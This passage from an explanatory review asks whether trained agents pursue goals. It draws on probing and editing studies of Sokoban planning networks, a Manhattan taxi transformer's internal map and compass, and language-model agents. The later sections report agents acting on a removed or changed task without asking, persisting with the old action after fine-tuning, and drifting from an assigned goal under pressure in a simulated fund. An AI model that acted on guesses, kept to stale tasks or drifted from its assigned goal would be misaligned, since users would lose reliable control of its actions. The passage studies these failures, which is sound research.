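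The reply cannbe refuted only if there is evidence of the confusion besides the failure itself. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent shot at a diver it was supposed to rescue because the diver was "misunderstood as an enemy", and ask how anyone could show this to be false. The claim would be testable if it came with a further prediction, for example that the agent also dodges divers as it dodges enemies.

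Suppose a goal description gives success and failure equal probability in each of ten changed games, because the agent might always be confused. Every possible set of results then has a probability of 1/1,024, so no result can refute the description, and it predicts no better than a coin toss. Now suppose someone lists beforehand which changes the agent can cope with, and so gives one result in each game a probability of 0.9. If eight of the ten predictions are correct, the results have a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043, more than four times the coin-toss figure. If only seven are correct, the probability is about 0.0005, half the coin-toss figure. A fair test therefore needs the agent's abilities settled in advance, because the goal can gain support only from a description that could also have predicted worse than chance.

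When the opponent in Pong freezes, the ball looks the same as before, and the agent's original score shows that it can move its paddle in time. The agent could still want to return the ball and miss because it takes the ball to be level with the opponent. But this explanation predicts exactly the same misses as "stay level with the opponent", so scores can't be used to tell the two apart.

Looking inside the network might show whether the agent is mistaken about where the ball is. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's internal activity, to estimate the ball's height as the network represents it. The training screens would need to show the ball and the opponent at different heights, because otherwise the probe might learn to read out the opponent's height instead. If the agent is mistaken about the ball, the probe's estimate should be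 close to the frozen opponent's height during play, and changing that internal signal to match the ball's true height should move the paddle there. If the network tracks the ball correctly and the paddle still follows the opponent, a mistake about the ball's position can't explain the agent's behaviour.

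## Sokoban agents: replanning when the walls change

Researchers have used probes in a similar way on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Routes often have to lead away from the target for a while, which makes Sokoban a better place to look for replanning than CoinRun, where the way forward was nearly always to the right.

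### Extra time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained an agent on Sokoban without giving it a model of what its moves do or a search procedure. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Its network has a memory. In the version that later researchers studied, three layers each run three times per move, and each layer's memory is a grid laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

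The agent behaved as though it planned. It rivalled agents with built-in planning and solved levels with more boxes than it had trained on. It also solved more levels when experimenters made it wait before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and found that waiting for six steps, which they called "thinking steps", raised its success rate by 4.7%.

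None of this evidence was decisive, because waiting could also help a network that only recognises dangerous patterns. Each time the layers run, they pass most detailed information only between neighbouring squares, so waiting gives information from the far side of the board time to arrive.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made levels in which the agent should need to wait for more thinking steps when a corridor is longer. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of the corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target earns a point but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. A search working back from the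 far end would produce this pattern. So would a rule that passes a warning along the corridor square by square, though it is hard to say how such a rule differs from a search.

In another set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting and most when it waited. The goal description "get every box onto a target" therefore predicts the wrong first push in all 200 unless it also specifies how long the agent needs to wait.

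Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 occasions when the agent walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level. Each step reduced its reward, so an ideal player would not do this. But giving the agent six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles, and when the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often stood still instead. The agent seems to circle to give itself time to work out a route before it pushes a box.

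### A map of arrows in the network's memory

Bush and colleagues looked for the route itself in their agent's memory. The agent had trained for 250 million moves and solved 97.3% of ordinary levels it had not seen before. They guessed that its memory held two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

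They trained probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers at a single square, or from a three-by-three patch of squares. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards a probe both for being right when it gives an answer and for finding all the cases where that answer is correct. Averaged over the four directions and "never", the scores for the network's second layer were:

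| What the probe predicts | One square of memory | One square of the picture | 3 × 3 patch of memory | 3 × 3 patch of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The picture is a weak baseline, because one square of it shows almost nothing about a route. Still, the network evidently stores at each square what it will later do there. Bush and colleagues also tested whether it stores a list of coming moves, such as left, left, up. Probes for the move a given number of steps ahead did only a little better with the network's memory than with the picture, so the network seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares rather than as a list of moves in order.

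The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, often along several routes at once. Sometimes an early route was impossible, for instance when the agent could not get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced it. Across 1,000 episodes, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions steadily better over the five thinking steps.

### Redrawing the arrows

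A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the arrows. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then marked the squares of the short route "never" and placed a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

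| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, using the probe's directions | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, using random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, using the probe's directions | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The arrows affect behaviour, although the margin for boxes in the first layer is modest. The edits supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest. It could not have done this if the arrows were a list of independent instructions.

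Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits in 2024 on difficult levels not designed for the purpose. They could turn a box in a chosen direction 49% of the time, and in at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5% of the time. The edits tended to fail when the push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing partway along a poor route, the agent usually switched to a better one. A goal description predicts this, but the board had not changed, so the recovery is only weak evidence of replanning.

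### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also changed the board in ways the agent had never met in training. They made these levels by hand so that the plans would be easy to see, and they show five examples of each change:

| Change | What the arrows did |
|---|---|
| No agent anywhere on the board | Linked boxes to targets, though in some such levels the plan later vanished |
| Five or six boxes and targets instead of four | Linked boxes to targets |
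| A new wall blocks the planned route after the first step | Formed a new route in all five levels |
| A wall disappears after one to three steps, opening a better route | Switched to the better route in three levels and kept the old one in two |

These are illustrations, and Bush and colleagues did not count successes over a larger set. The pictures show the arrows during the first six steps, but not whether the agent finished the level. Even if the five blocked routes had been a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

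The agent's response to the blocked routes counts against the rule that it simply carries out its stored arrows, because it would then have kept the old route and pushed the box towards the new wall. But a rule that works out fresh arrows from the current board predicts the same new routes as the goal of getting boxes onto targets. A board with one more wall looks like any other level, so a network with no memory between moves could pass this test by treating every board as a new puzzle. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in such a network. For the agent with a memory, the board was unfamiliar only in that it conflicted with the plan the agent had already stored.

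The disappearing walls are more informative, because the old route still works:

| Description | After a wall blocks the route | After a wall disappears |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the boxes onto the targets" | New route | Either route |
| "Get the boxes onto the targets in as few steps as possible" | New route | Better route |
| "Work out the arrows afresh from each board" | New route | Better route |
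| "Keep a finished route until something blocks it" | New route | Old route, if it was finished |

The two levels in which the agent kept its old route count against both descriptions that always predict the better route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The timing fits this idea, since the agent switched routes in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. But there were only five levels, and they also differed in layout. Even if the agent were equally likely to fail at either kind of wall change, both failures would be in levels with disappearing walls 22% of the time. Removing the same wall from the same level at different moments would be a much better test of whether timing matters.

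On boards without an agent, there is no behaviour to predict, so a description of what the agent does cannot be used to make predictions. Bush and colleagues reasoned that a search for routes between boxes and targets should run whenever a board contains both, and in the examples it did. They could not explain why some of the plans later disappeared.

### How the network finds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these channels, the numbers mark future routes. For example, one channel has high values on squares from which a box will move right.

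The network builds a route by repeating a few operations. It marks some squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, favouring straight lines over turns. A wall produces a negative number, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it so that another can form. If two routes form for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

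The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 route channels at each step cut the number of levels solved by 58%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

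This mechanism might explain the results with changing walls. A new wall erases the route it blocks, but when a wall disappears, the old route remains and suppresses any new one. If so, the agent should adapt more reliably to walls that appear than to walls that disappear, especially once a route has settled. The goal of finishing quickly gives no reason to expect this difference. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on enough levels.

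### Short routes and finished routes

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's comparison of routes has no built-in preference for short ones. The agent loses reward with every step, but the numbers that mark a route do not appear to include this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its network extends routes a little at a time and finishes the short ones sooner.

They checked this by writing two routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose marks were stronger when it reached the target. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

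The goal "push the box to the target by the shortest route" predicts the wrong choice in the first case. "Push the box to the target" is correct in both cases but doesn't predict which route the agent will take. From the mechanism, the researchers expected that the agent could choose the longer route if that route had a head start, although they had to edit the network's memory to create a situation where this mattered.

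Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through reasoning of its own. In 2024, they reported with low confidence that the network did not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a record of each plan's value and found none. In the later study, they interpret the strength of a route's marks as something like a value. This seems rather generous, since the marks don't reflect the penalty for each step, but the predictions about routes don't depend on that interpretation.

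### Whether the mechanism supports the goal description

A full account of this mechanism would be a rule description. It would explain how the weights turn the colours on the board into the next move, without needing to mention what the agent wants. But the calculation extends routes backward from the target squares until they meet the boxes, so it is difficult to describe briefly what the weights do without describing a search for ways to reach targets.

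Someone who prefers to describe the agent by rules can fairly say that the goal is now redundant. "Extend the path straight ahead" and "erase a path that hits a wall" are both heuristics, and neither contains a goal. This fits well with Belrose and Pope's picture of a network as a collection of heuristics.

But a goal has to predict better than a rule of similar complexity, and the network, with about 1.29 million weights, is far more complex than a goal that fits in one sentence, "push every box to a target by a route that works". An equally short rule, such as "push each box towards the nearest target", fails whenever the route has to lead away from the target first. The goal description would probably predict better on ordinary levels, though none of these studies compared the two.

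On large boards, the mechanism explains the network's failures better than the goal description does. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on larger boards, after replacing its final stage, which accepts only one board size. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed on all the larger ones, however long they let it compute. Nothing in the goal explains a limit at that size. The later study found that on boards much larger than those in training, the marks fade as the network extends a route further. Multiplying the weights that carry the marks by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

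The mechanism therefore gives the goal description limited support, and knowing it helps us judge where to trust that description. Extending a path one square at a time works in much the same way with new walls or extra boxes, so the goal description should still predict well in those cases. It should predict badly when routes are much longer than any in training. Someone who had only watched the agent succeed on small boards would have to guess at this difference.

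Even this mechanism leaves some behaviour unexplained. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. In one level the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. Someone who says the agent has a goal could attribute this to a lack of ability, but would have had trouble predicting it from the agent's success elsewhere.

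In all of these experiments, the agent learned to do what the engineers intended and rewarded, which was to get boxes onto target squares. Its replanning is therefore not evidence that an agent will replan towards a proxy goal.

An experimenter could combine the two by putting a blue mat under every target during training and moving the mats elsewhere afterwards. If the agent pushed boxes to the mats, the experimenter could block the route to one mat partway through. The goal "get boxes onto mats" predicts a new route to the same mat, while a rule that only carries out stored arrows predicts a push towards the wall. The experimenter could also check the network's memory before the agent touches a box, since routes should already be growing backward from the mats.

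## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes: forced detours

In Sokoban, the routes in the network's memory matched what the agent later did. Looking inside a network can also change how we interpret a test it failed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions through Manhattan, and concluded from the networks' mistakes that they had no coherent map of the city. A later study found an accurate map inside one of these networks, and a signal that points towards the destination.

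The networks are transformers, the kind used in modern language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Each sequence gives a taxi's origin and destination, then the compass direction of each move between intersections, and finally a stop marker. The networks are trained only to predict the next item and get no reward for reaching the destination.

Vafa and colleagues used three sets of routes over the city's 4,580 intersections. The first contained the shortest paths between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. For the second, they added random delays to the streets before finding the shortest paths. The third contained random walks of up to about 100 moves. A random walk has no intended destination, so the "destination" at the start of its sequence is just where the walk ended.

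### Overruling the model's choices

Given pairs of origins and destinations that were not in their training data, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The researchers then overruled some of the models' moves. A random detour replaced the model's choice with any legal move, and an adversarial detour replaced it with the legal move that the model ranked lowest. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. These are the percentages of valid routes:

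| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

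The shortest-path model's routes average about 39 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly two thirds of them should have no detour. About the same share were valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

Unlike the blocked alleys in the rat experiments, these detours leave every street open. The model can often return to its old route a few moves later, so the test mostly measures recovery from displacement, and recovery is only weak evidence of replanning.

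### Why random walks helped

A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so after a forced detour the shortest-path model has to continue a sequence unlike any it trained on. A random walk can turn in any legal direction at any time, so a random detour resembles the training data of a model trained on random walks. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, gives much the same explanation, that the random data may have contained a wider variety of next steps.

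The random-walk model also had about 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path model, but that is probably not the main reason it handled detours better. The near-shortest model had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, and a larger network, but handled detours no better.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on small grids. A model trained to predict random walks developed a set of coordinates for the grid and predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on a larger grid. Another model learned to read a walk that visited every square once and then give the shortest path between two squares. It was perfect on that task but solved only 3.6% of straight crossings of the larger grid. After more training, with random walks in place of the orderly ones, it solved 78% of the crossings. But it still worked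 out its position from the list of past directions, so varied data can make a model more robust without changing its basic method.

### The case against a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues also tested pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% when they followed the other route. The random-walk model passed in half of the cases, and the other two models passed in 10% or fewer.

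They then drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added the same proportion of random errors to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and blamed this for the failed detours.

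Some evidence already supported the other side. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk model's activity 99% of the time, but the probe alone could not show whether the network used this information.

### A map and a compass inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model. They computed a location code for each intersection by averaging the network's activity over many visits and subtracting the overall average. Using these codes, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. Another set of probes correctly predicted the destination of 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the probes' training.

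They also showed that the network uses the codes. In 200 scenes, they replaced the code for the taxi's real location with the code for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of scenes, the network then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the false location. It chose that move in 8% of scenes when they used the code for a random intersection instead, and never without the edit.

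The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the network's activity in each group, and found a plane in which the angle of the activity gives that direction. On new rides, the compass had a median error of 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. They noticed the signal while exploring the network's activity, so they didn't predict it in advance.

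When they set the compass to a chosen direction for up to 12 moves, the taxi went that way, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still obeyed the streets but often failed to arrive:

| Distance to the destination at the start | Arrived with the compass | Arrived without it | Arrived after removal of a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% | 100% |
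| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% | 94% |

At least 99.5% of moves were still legal without the compass, so the network has partly separate mechanisms for staying on the streets and for heading towards the destination. A description such as "takes legal turns", which leaves out the destination, fits the damaged network much better than the intact one.

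### How overlapping location codes cause illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues then asked why a network with an accurate map makes illegal moves. They repeated the test that produced the implied street maps. Its destinations are typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The network reached 81% of these destinations and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. With adversarial detours at 75% of moves, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides and stopped at the destination on about 63%.

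They attribute most illegal moves to interference between location codes. Each code is a direction in a space of 1,600 dimensions, but nearly all the variation among the 4,516 codes lies in just 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions can be at right angles to each other in that smaller space, so the codes have to overlap. On average, a code is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the network marks the taxi's true location with a strength of 500. A code 48 degrees away is then also active, at 500 × cos 48°, or about 335, which leaves a margin of 165. If the strength falls to 200, the margin shrinks to 66. A disturbance that favours the wrong code by 100 would make the wrong intersection the most active one at a strength of 200, but not at 500.

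Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so a move that is legal at the mistaken location is usually legal at the true one. The network can then recover its position from its record of recent locations. Illegal moves become likely when the signal for the true location is so weak that a very different code is stronger.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Moments with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 left make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of rides to distant destinations, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves. A single forced move does not particularly damage the location code, but repeated adversarial detours drive the taxi away from its destination, and after 60 moves it is typically still about 30 moves away.

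Strengthening the correct location code after every move directly tested this explanation. The share of rides to distant destinations that had no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the illegal rides. Success with adversarial detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. Interference is clearly one cause, but either the strengthening didn't fully correct it or the detours cause other problems too. On about a tenth of detour rides, for example, the network stopped in the wrong place.

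The reanalysis also weakens the evidence from paired routes. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented the correct location at the end of both routes. The failures came later, as the continuations grew long. The model still fails by Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering the map, which is based on the routes a model can produce. But they were wrong to treat bad routes as a sign of a bad internal map.

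### What the failed detours left open

Before anyone had examined the models' internals, the goal description, "it heads for the named destination", predicted that a model able to find its way would recover from a detour. The extrapolation description, "it continues the kinds of routes it trained on", predicted trouble once a forced move made the route unfamiliar. The shortest-path and near-shortest models did have trouble, as the extrapolation description predicted. The random-walk model recovered from random detours, which fits both descriptions because its training data included similar detours.

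It would have been natural to infer that the two fragile models only chained together familiar turns and had nothing that pointed at the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a working compass in both:

| Training routes | Error when steering by the compass | Intersections identified reliably | Success with adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 25.8° | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Near-shortest paths | 23.2° | 17.1% | 0.2% |
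| Random walks | 18.1° | 99.6% | 63.1% |

A model can therefore fail almost every detour test even though an internal signal for the destination's direction guides its moves. The fragile models mainly lacked a reliable estimate of the taxi's position. Errors in that estimate affect the choice of legal turns more than the direction to the destination. If the destination is 30 blocks away, misplacing the taxi by three blocks changes the direction by less than six degrees, but the streets may be completely different.

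The same abilities appeared at different times during training. In a smaller random-walk model, the compass error had fallen to 33 degrees after 700 training steps, but the model still failed every detour. After 10,000 steps, the error was 19 degrees and detour success was 29%. After 300,000 steps, when training ended, the compass error had barely fallen further, but detour success had reached 77%. Over the same period, the share of intersections that the researchers could identify reliably rose from 71% to nearly 100%.

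The goal description's original prediction, that the shortest-path model would recover after a detour, is still wrong. But there is now evidence, apart from the failure itself, that the model's ability is to blame. There was no such evidence for most of the Atari agents. The improved description, "it heads for the destination but often loses its place", also makes the new prediction that better information about its location should help the shortest-path model survive detours. The repair helped the random-walk model, but Beckmann and colleagues do not report trying it on the other two models during detours.

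### Changing the training objective

Detour results can also change while the routes and destinations stay the same. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random walks. One network learned to predict the next move and also to predict its own next internal state from its current state and that move. The second task should encourage it to keep a compact record of where it is.

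When random detours were forced at 75% of moves, this network produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85% for one trained only to predict the next move. A third network, trained to predict several moves ahead, also scored 95%, so predicting internal states isn't the only way to get the improvement. These figures can't be compared directly with the 74% in the original study, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, used a narrower network, and chose destinations no more than 50 moves away.

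The advantage nearly disappeared when Beckmann and colleagues tested two of these networks on adversarial detours. The one that predicted its internal states succeeded 78.5% of the time and the ordinary one 77.5%. A detour score therefore depends on the training objective, the length of training and the choice of detours, as well as on whether the network has a target.

### Whether the compass favours a goal

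Even a network that only imitates random walks needs something like a compass. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives the exact probabilities for a random walk on an open grid that has to end at a known square after a set number of steps. If the final square is d squares to the east and τ steps remain, they are:

- east: (1 + d/τ)² / 4
- west: (1 − d/τ)² / 4
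- north and south: (1 − (d/τ)²) / 4 each

With four squares to go and ten steps left, the walker goes east 49% of the time and west 9%. With 40 steps left, the figures are 30% and 20%. East is more common because the walks that end in the right place contain more eastward steps, not because anyone wants to go east. A good predictor therefore has to take the direction of the destination into account. The taxi model has no information about how many moves remain, but its best prediction would still favour moves towards the destination.

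The description "continue a random walk that ends at the named destination" also predicts the taxi's usual routes better than "get there by a short route". In trips that started 10 to 25 moves from the destination, the random-walk model's successful routes averaged 3.7 times the necessary length, and it often passed the destination and looped back before stopping. When Beckmann and colleagues changed one internal signal, the average fell to 1.3 times and the model reached the destination only slightly less often, so the network could evidently take much more direct routes than it normally did.

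Someone could fairly object that a rule for ending at a named place also contains a target. A stricter rival would be "take a legal move, and prefer ones that point towards the destination". The compass gives only a straight-line direction, whereas the Sokoban network stored whole routes. To test whether the rule or the goal better describes the network, an experimenter could choose trips where one-way streets force the taxi to start by driving away from its destination. A planner should start in the right direction, while a network that relied on its compass would tend to start the wrong way.

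In all of these experiments, the input names the destination, so the target can be changed simply by editing the input. When Beckmann and colleagues kept a ride the same but changed the named destination to the taxi's current intersection, the average probability of stopping rose from below 0.1% to 55%. The network uses the target it receives, but these experiments cannot show whether training would give a network a target that nobody had named.

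## Language-model agents whose assigned task is changed or removed

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools or a simulated world. Like the taxi network, it receives its target as part of its input. Someone writes the task in plain words in the prompt, the text the model reads before each action. An experimenter can delete or replace those words and leave everything else alone. This is a much cleaner change than feeding a rat or making it ill, or retraining a game-playing agent.

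The prompt usually also contains a record of what the agent has done so far, so one could describe the agent as following the rule of taking whatever step follows naturally from its recent actions and observations. In ordinary use, this rule and the goal "do the assigned task" mostly predict the same actions, because the recent steps were part of the task, but their predictions differ when the task is changed.

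### A task that reads "xxxx"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 moments from the middle of agents' runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (buying products from a simulated online shop). They replaced the task with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. They told the agents that they could ask a question instead of acting. Five models each gave ten responses at every moment.

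The researchers then separated moments that suggested a definite next step from those that left a choice open. An agent that has just picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe has an obvious next step, which is to open the safe. One that has picked up the phone and gone nowhere still has to choose a destination. These are the percentages of responses in which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, acted without asking what the task was:

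| Environment | All moments | Next step suggested | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3 | 99.7 | 28.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7 | 60.2 | 1.8 |
| WebShop | 94.6 | 100 | 89.2 |

The rule predicts that the agent will act when there is an obvious next step. The goal description is also compatible with acting, even though the agent has no stated task, because the history comes from a run in which an agent knew the task and is therefore evidence of what it was. An agent that wanted to do its assigned task could act when the history made the task clear and ask when it did not, which is roughly what GPT-5.6-Sol did in ALFWorld. In one WebShop response, another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, noted that it had already selected grey curtains, assumed that grey was required ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them.

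This defence is weaker for the other WebShop results. GPT-5.6-Sol usually acted even when it had not yet chosen an option such as a size or colour. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash noted that the task was missing or unclear, and a separate model classified all 920 as depending on the missing details.

Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions. In ALFWorld, they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", which is still easy to understand, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld, the researchers removed information such as which result belonged with which box, and its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. In 59 of the 62 matched episodes where it succeeded with the full task and failed with the damaged one, it never asked for the missing information, although it could have. This result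 favours the rule, because an agent trying to complete the task has a good reason to ask which box to use.

### A new task in an old context

Giving the agent a complete new task is a better test than removing its task, because the agent doesn't have to guess what to do. Liu and colleagues built 458 cases in which the next action from the original run did not suit the new task. For example, the recorded action might select blue on a product page when the new task is to select red. They checked that the agent could still complete each new task, then measured how often it took the old action.

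They made these measurements while fine-tuning seven models, which means training them further, in this case on recorded runs with full task descriptions. These are the percentages for two of the models:

| Model and environment | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 0.6 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 7.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
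| Ministral-8B, ALFWorld | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Ministral-8B, ScienceWorld | 2.2 | 8.6 | 33.1 |
| Ministral-8B, WebShop | 4.9 | 1.9 | 22.9 |

In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, the percentage was higher after 800 updates than before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning was tried only on Qwen3-4B and had a similar effect, raising its rate in WebShop from 10.0% to 34.8%. Training on examples that began by restating the task did not prevent the problem. One agent trained this way correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

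Still, the rule predicts the old action every time, so it was wrong for about 86% of Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld responses even after fine-tuning. But a response that avoids the old action may not suit the new task either. After training on all three environments together, 77.8% of Qwen3-8B's WebShop responses matched an action that the researchers had verified as suitable for the new task, and 11.4% matched the old action. The goal description clearly predicts better there. In ALFWorld, 13.3% matched a verified action and 7.2% matched the old one. The other responses may include different suitable actions, so we cannot tell from these figures which description predicts better in ALFWorld.

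The fine-tuned agents resemble the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever after outcome devaluation, possibly for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can learn to predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the task or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks, and training on these examples rewards both equally.

But the comparison with habit is imperfect. The experimenters changed an instruction and did not make any outcome worthless. The history also still showed the agent working on the old task, so an agent that persisted might have been using that history to work out what its user wanted. And Adams's overtrained rats had repeated one action for one reward hundreds of times, whereas the models had trained on many different tasks.

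A model may rarely take the old action before fine-tuning because it is bad at choosing sensible actions for any task. Fine-tuning could then raise the rate just by making the model more competent. To check this, an experimenter could compare how often the model takes that action under the old task and under the new one at each stage of training.

The researchers' proposed remedy provides some evidence that competence is not the whole explanation. For each training example, they calculate how improbable the recorded response is under a similar but different task, and divide this by how improbable it is under the original task. (They measure improbability by the average negative log probability of each word or part of a word.) If this ratio r falls below its value at the start of training, they add a penalty proportional to:

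log r at the start − log r now

The penalty discourages the model from giving a response the same probability under both tasks. Qwen3-8B trained with this penalty succeeded 47.6% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also took the old action less often, so a model can become more competent without becoming more likely to persist with its old task.

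### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent may also stop following a task that nobody has changed. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this "goal drift" in agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal but never directly instructed it to change.

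One drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models tested had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when the prompt also said that profit was their "one and only goal". How well the goal description predicted their behaviour therefore depended heavily on how firmly the prompt stated the goal.

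In a harder version, the agents first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step, then had to notice when to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investments never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept some of its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit.

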